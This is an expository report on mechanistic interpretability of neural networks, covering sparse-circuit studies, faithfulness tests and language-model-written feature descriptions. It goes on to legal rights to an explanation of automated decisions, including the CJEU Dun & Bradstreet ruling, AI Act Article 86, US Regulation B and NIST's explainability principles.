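Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by *ablation*, or disabling parts of a model. The model could still do the task with only the circuit working, but did much worse with only the circuit disabled. A list of the seven nodes and four connections with their weights would be a description, like the printout of the digit network. The three steps also explain why the model closed two brackets rather than one.

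### Predicting new mistakes

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets, and someone who understands the second step can predict two mistakes. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list should raise the average, making the model close two brackets when only one is open. A very long nested list should lower the average, making the model close too few. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give an average of only 0.05, which is less than one open bracket gave after ten tokens.

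The model made both mistakes. It made the second even with all its parts working, and the mistake varied with the size of the average in the channel that carries it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The account predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, which is good evidence that it explains the model's behaviour. The makers of the digit network couldn't predict its misreading of the 9, even though they could see every weight.

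The success is still small. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They understood the third, which tracks a variable's data type, only in outline. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the summary have another 1,217. The three steps don't explain what all of these connections do on other text.

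Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, so companies are unlikely to build their best models this way. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quote type represented in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

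### Same outputs, different steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that a valid mechanistic explanation must meet:

- **Model-level:** it is about the network itself, not, for example, how other software chooses among the network's outputs.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist inside the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to result, not just a correlation or a general law.
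- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The bracket account seems to meet all four conditions. "Quote detector" alone fails the third because it names one part, not a chain of steps. None of the conditions refers to a reader, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi can count the full computational trace as a valid explanation, though a poor one.

An account can also give the right outputs but the wrong steps. The six-weight network that returns |x₁ − x₂| adds the outputs of two units, which are 3 and 0 for the input (5, 2). An account that says the network finds the larger input, finds the smaller one and subtracts would give the right output for every input, but nothing in it corresponds to the second unit. If that unit is disabled, the network still returns 3 for (5, 2) but returns 0 for (2, 5).

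Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model. They want accounts that are also *explanatorily faithful*. An account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs.

Pruning may produce a circuit that matches a model's outputs without showing how the model computes them. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' approach on simple English stories. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged…" with "him", to match the first name. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The full model didn't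 use this method, because it still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability in those cases, so they had matched the model's outputs on the original sentences by a different method.

Drori also tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about ten, so it was at least easier to find. A reply to the post suggests that pruning can find nodes for a nonsense task because someone free to choose which of thousands of parts to disable can pick ones whose effects cancel out in just the right way. The reply recommends disabling random or deliberately awkward combinations instead.

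Drori set disabled parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. Drori also didn't test the bracket circuit. The account of that circuit has better support than pruning alone can give, because one of its predictions held in the full model. But the dense models that failed on long lists may use different parts, since any method that averages brackets would have this weakness.

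The problem affects *cross-layer transcoders* as well as pruning. These are trained substitutes for parts of a network, and researchers use them to trace circuits in larger models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings were already known, that a transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same outputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) found no separate audit of the faithfulness of these transcoders or the diagrams made from them.

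### Incompatible mechanisms and dead salmon

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) each explained how a network solves the same algorithmic task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that both explanations looked valid, but Wu and colleagues noticed that the mechanisms contradict each other. The two explanations can't both be correct as complete accounts of the same network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue for judging explanations by virtues such as simplicity. These virtues may help researchers decide which account to examine first, but the simpler one could still be wrong. It would be more useful to find an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results, like disabling the second unit of the six-weight network.

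Such tests can be hard to interpret, because a network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this *overdetermination*. If researchers disable one mechanism, another may still produce the behaviour, and they could wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. Different teams could also find different real mechanisms and each mistake theirs for the whole explanation.

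The paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for how many would seem related by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examines a version of BERT, a well-known language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance. This can happen because even random weights can preserve some of the differences between the input words. But a researcher who saw only the probe's result might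 conclude that BERT had learned to recognise opinions.

A standard statistical correction removes the chance correlations. Other false findings are harder to remove, and the paper cites studies in which feature attribution, circuit discovery and several other methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained one gives a clearly stronger result. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false findings and made many effects much smaller. However, it can't show which of two mechanisms a trained network uses, because both may do better than chance.

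In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a system people fully understood, a simulated microprocessor from early home computers running three video games. They removed transistors one at a time and found some that only one game needed. A transistor needed only by Donkey Kong performs some elementary operation that the game happens to depend on, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods found real patterns in the chip's activity but didn't reveal how it processes information, which Jonas and Kording could tell only because engineers had designed it. Similarly, the parts of the bracket circuit are necessary for closing lists, but they may also do other things.

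### Proposals for stricter inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out principles meant to prevent such mistakes. Researchers should treat the idea that a neuron or circuit is the right thing to study as a hypothesis, and remember that every result depends on how they measured it. They should also distinguish several claims that are easily confused. The table applies these to the bracket circuit.

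| Claim | Evidence in the bracket study |
| --- | --- |
| The model contains the information | one channel's value rises with the depth of the list |
| The model uses the information | disabling the circuit makes the model do worse |
| The part has a particular role | averaging predicts the mistakes on long lists |
| The parts depend on one another in a particular way | the second head reads the average that the first one writes |
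| The mechanism is the same elsewhere | dense models make the same mistake, but perhaps through other parts |

One of their examples shows why the second and third claims differ. Temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs its singing. Permanently destroying the region also impairs the singing at first, but it then recovers. The region clearly affects singing, but the song can't depend on it in the way the first experiment suggests. Silencing it apparently disturbs other regions, which can later work without it.

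Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, focus more on how explanations of single parts fit together. They want the descriptions of the parts, combined as the parts are connected, to describe the whole. The descriptions of the six-weight network meet this requirement, because each unit returns how much one input exceeds the other, or 0 if it doesn't, and adding the two results gives the distance between the inputs.

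Calling each unit "a mathematical function" would also be true, but nobody could work out the network's behaviour from it. Gauderis and colleagues exclude such descriptions by requiring that someone could rebuild each part from its description, with an error no larger than a chosen limit ε:

d(what the part does, what the rebuilt part does) ≤ ε

Here d measures the difference between the two. Gauderis and colleagues prefer the least complex of the accounts that pass. This improves on Merry and colleagues' formal test, which would have passed the empty sentence about 10,000 inputs. They accept that complexity depends on the reader's goals and abilities, but to avoid having to ask people, Gauderis and colleagues measure the complexity of the model's structure instead. They argue that under certain conditions a simpler structure also allows a shorter explanation.

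### Descriptions that machines write and check

Even a small network has too many parts for people to describe by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to describe them. This makes it harder to defend the Handbook's claim that an account read only by machines serves verification. Palacio and colleagues base that claim on the idea that understanding "can be thought of as being unique to humans", but they give no further argument for this idea.

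Their claim fits one new method very well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short computer program that identifies such places. To test the program, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered:

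recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.00, removing the weight raises it to 2.10, and restoring the weight in the chosen places brings it down to 2.02. The recovery is then 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. Restoring the weight everywhere *except* those places should help very little, and the program must not select more than half of the text. Without these conditions, a program could get a perfect recovery by selecting every place.

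In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% of the nonzero weights tested reliably passed on text that the language model hadn't seen. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse model, 1.5% for the first model's dense counterpart and 0.4% for another dense model. Even in the most favourable case, most weights had no reliable short description. A description that passes also identifies only where a weight matters, such as near "called" and "shouted", and not what the weight does there. "Verification" is the right word for this process, because a computer writes, runs and scores the program without anyone having to understand anything.

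The case is less clear when the descriptions are in English. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Earlier manual analysis had found that the model first retrieves the state and then its capital. ADAG groups neurons that respond to the same input words and promote the same next words. One language model describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's scores on a set of texts. The description's grade is the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 would be perfect.

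Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had already identified. For the words a group responds to, the AI's and the expert's average grades were almost the same, at 0.774 and 0.779. For the words it promotes, the AI scored higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. But the AI had 20 attempts at each description, and only the best counted. The grader was also a language model, which may use another model's wording more easily than a person would.

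Interventions give evidence that doesn't depend on the grader. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues disabled a group labelled "Dallas Texas", that probability fell to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Disabling a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, as one would expect if the model still recalled the state but no longer retrieved its capital.

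The Handbook would count the grading as verification. But a person can read the same labels afterwards and learn why Llama answered "Austin". Arora and colleagues think that even if researchers fully worked out a network's mechanisms, they would still need language models to put the result into words people can understand. Under Fleisher's condition, a good label could put someone in a position to understand even before anyone had read it. A description can therefore serve both for verification by a machine and for explanation to a person.

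Some AI systems now also do the work that people want explanations to help them with. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features in circuits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions a test from May 2026 in which a language model had to choose which of several similar features would change another model's response to a prompt. The model based its choice on either descriptions of the features or information about what they connect to. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents test hypotheses about circuits, and each experiment must include at least one intervention.

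If a person used a description to predict what a change would do and then planned an experiment to check the prediction, we would take this as good evidence that she understood the description. The same success seems to be at least some evidence of understanding in a machine, unless understanding also requires something that these tests don't measure. Palacio and colleagues can still reserve the word "explanation" for people. There is a good reason to do so in XAI, because an account that an AI can use may be as useless to a person as the Breakout network's weights. Finding out whether ADAG's labels explain Llama to people would take a test like Hase and Bansal's.

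## What courts and official standards accept as an explanation

When a company claims to have explained a decision and the person affected disagrees, judges have to decide whether a description of a model explains anything, a question researchers can leave open. One such dispute, which began with a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month, reached the EU's highest court.

### A refused phone contract

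A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes an important decision about them without human involvement.

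The company gave CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weighting. In 2019, an Austrian court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the score had come about. The company told her nothing more, but the city authorities in Vienna, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK sued again, and a second court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed:

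- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. She had good reason to check it, because the score she had received indicated very good credit standing, but she had lost the contract because of an assessment that indicated the opposite.

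### Neither a formula nor every step

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what makes information "meaningful". The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025 that a company can't meet its duty by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" or by describing in detail every step the software took, because neither would be "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation".

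Both are descriptions in this report's sense, and both could be complete and correct. Erasmus and colleagues' deduction of a mammogram's classification consists of the same kind of material. They could accept the ruling, since they too would give a patient something easier to understand, but a company can't cite their theory to show that handing over the weights fulfils its duty.

The Court began with the wording of the GDPR, which differs between languages. In Dutch and Portuguese the information must be useful, in Romanian relevant, and in Spanish and Polish important. The English and German words can mean either understandable or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both understandable and valuable. It also cited another article of the GDPR, which requires companies to use clear and plain language.

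The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right. People can contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, but these rights don't fully protect someone who isn't in a position to understand the reasons for it. The Court concluded that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles "in such a way that the data subject can understand" which of her personal data it used. This is very close to the Handbook's definition, and it helps answer whether an explanation must achieve understanding or only aim at it. A company that provides a page of algebra has not done enough, even if it sincerely hopes the algebra will help. But the Court required only a description the customer can understand, not proof that she had understood it. Fleisher's condition, that an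 explanation must put people in a position to understand, fits the judgment better than a test of either actual understanding or good intentions.

An explanation has to give the procedure and principles "actually applied", as well as being easy to follow. "We gave your data equal weighting" is simple, but it couldn't explain the refusal if the operator had received a different assessment. The Court held that if there were two conflicting results, the company would have to explain the difference.

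### What would have changed the result

For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a company calculates scores with this invented formula and refuses anyone below 400:

score = 300 + 20 × years at current address + 2 × age

A 30-year-old who moved a year ago scores 380. With one more year at her address, and everything else the same, she would have scored 400 and passed. She would also have passed if she had been 40. The first fact tells her roughly when to apply again, while the second may give her grounds to complain about how the company uses age. The Court didn't specify which changes a company should mention, so a company could easily choose the one that embarrasses it less.

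This formula is also short enough for most people to follow if someone explains what the numbers mean. The Court rejected only the "mere" communication of a "complex" formula, so its ruling doesn't seem to prevent a company from using a simple formula as part of an explanation.

However, a company must still give an explanation when its model is complex. The suggested method makes this demand realistic even for a neural network that nobody understands, because the company can change the data, run the network again and report what happens. But the result isn't quite an account of the procedure "actually applied", because two models can respond to a change in the same way and still calculate their answers differently, as Baehrens and colleagues noted about their gradients. The Court apparently accepted this kind of answer because it helps a person contest a decision, even if she learns little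 from it about how the model works.

### Trade secrets and who sees the formula

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it didn't have to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a country can't settle the matter in advance with such a rule. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see.

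The formula may therefore still be needed, even though it doesn't explain the decision to the customer. A short explanation is easier to understand but harder to check. CK couldn't have found out from the words "equal weighting" alone whether they were true, but an expert with the formula and the data could check them. Rizzo and colleagues draw a similar distinction between evidence and its interpretation. Here the complete description is the evidence, which someone can use to test the explanation.

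The right covers only decisions that software makes alone, but the Court interprets this broadly. In 2023 it decided that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*. The law could still change, as the EU was negotiating amendments to the GDPR when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared in 2026.

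### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. "High-risk" refers to uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, education and credit assessment. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

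Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI's output. If a loan officer reads an AI's recommendation and then refuses a loan, the applicant could ask what part the AI played. Explaining the model alone wouldn't be enough, because the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the recommendation.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

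It is also unclear when people can start to use the right in Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A few weeks earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the Act. It left Article 86 unchanged but, for the uses that article covers, postponed the high-risk classification rules until 2 December 2027. The right has therefore formally existed since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet.

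The amendment also largely exempts systems already in use by December 2027 unless their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A rejected loan applicant may therefore get little help from Article 86 until December 2027, or longer if her bank keeps its old software.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

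In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender that rejects an applicant either to state its specific reasons or to tell her that she has 60 days to request them, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. The reasons must be the principal ones. The lender can't just refer to its internal standards or say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*.

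Telling an applicant that she scored 380 and the pass mark was 400 is accurate and implies the refusal, but it doesn't tell her why her score was so low, which is presumably what she wants to know. Under both the American rule and the European judgment, a correct statement about the model is not enough if it doesn't answer that question.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rule, applied it to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it wrote that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the law firm Krieg DeVault quotes it. In CFPB (2023), the Bureau wrote that lenders using AI can't pick reasons from its sample forms that don't match the actual reasons.

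The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to a summary of the notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the Bureau gave no objection to the content of any of these documents. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies. The Bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes.

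One of these changes could still make the reasons less useful to applicants. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer included the "effects test", which covered lending practices that disadvantaged some groups, whether or not the lender intended it. An applicant may still learn that a factor counted against her but be less able to use this to challenge the lender.

The phrase "principal reasons" also assumes that a model's decision has a few main reasons that someone can identify. This is easy for the invented formula but harder for a neural network that uses income and age in combination. Bordt and colleagues pointed out that attribution methods often disagree, so two lenders with identical models could give the same applicant different "principal reasons" if they used different methods.

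### Understanding as a means of contesting a decision

In these laws, understanding is mostly a means to something else. The GDPR right helps people contest decisions. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), the Austrian social affairs ministry's manual for businesses on Article 86, describes an explanation as often necessary before people can claim compensation or go to court. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex and religion, and applicants who know why they were refused can more easily notice discrimination.

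A purpose like this specifies what the person has to understand, which the Handbook's definition doesn't do. CK needed to know enough to tell whether the company had used wrong data or treated her unfairly. She didn't need to be able to predict how it would score her neighbours, which is roughly what a forward simulation test would have measured.

But the judgment isn't evidence about what people understand, because the Court didn't cite any experiments in which customers read formulas or explanations. Its view of complex formulas is very plausible, and the apartment experiments support it, since people in them predicted a model poorly even with its eight weights in front of them. That doesn't show that customers would understand the alternative the Court suggested, and a letter that satisfies a judge could still confuse most of the people who receive it.

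The law also has to consider trade secrets and other people's privacy, so a legally sufficient explanation can leave out something that would have helped the customer. These rules were written for people affected by decisions, so an engineer who wants to repair the scoring model may well need the formula that was no use to CK.

### NIST's four principles

An American government agency has proposed a definition that covers more of these purposes but separates explaining from being understood. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a month before Palacio and colleagues presented the Handbook. The principles aren't law. They are meant for AI systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable:

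- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system gave its output or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. A system for identifying birds, for example, should say that it can't find a bird in a photograph of an apple.

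The first principle is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". A printout of the digit network's 26,506 parameters would probably meet it because the parameters are evidence about how the network works. The Handbook would call the printout an explanation only if it helped someone understand.

The table applies both definitions to three things a company could send a rejected customer. The first and third use the invented formula's method on a larger scale, and the second is what CK received.

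| What the customer receives | NIST: explanation? | NIST: meaningful? | NIST: accurate? | Handbook: explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a long, correct formula without a key | yes | not to most customers | yes | not for most customers |
| "we gave your data equal weighting" | yes | an Austrian court found it insufficient | doubtful | doubtful |
| a true statement of what would have changed the result | yes | probably | yes, but incomplete | probably |

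NIST's version separates accuracy from meaningfulness, which makes it easier to say what is wrong with a bad explanation. The formula is accurate but not meaningful, and a simple story about the model could have the opposite problem. Researchers can also test the two properties separately, as Baer and colleagues did with heatmaps. But a company can truthfully advertise "explanations" that nobody understands, unless its customers know to ask about the other principles.

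The European judgment is compatible with both definitions. A formula that isn't "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation" could be a poor explanation, under NIST's definition, or no explanation at all. The Court only had to decide whether the company had given CK what it owed her, and under either definition the company had not done so.

Phillips and colleagues, like the Handbook, are unclear about whether recipients must actually understand an explanation. They first require explanations to be "understandable" to the intended recipients, but later write that a system meets the principle if the recipient "understands" them.

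Like Schuster and Boge, they think the right balance between accuracy and ease of understanding depends on the purpose. One of their examples is the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It doesn't include forecasters' reasons for expecting a tornado, so by some measures it isn't very accurate as an explanation. But it gives people a reason to take shelter at once, and a fuller account could delay them.
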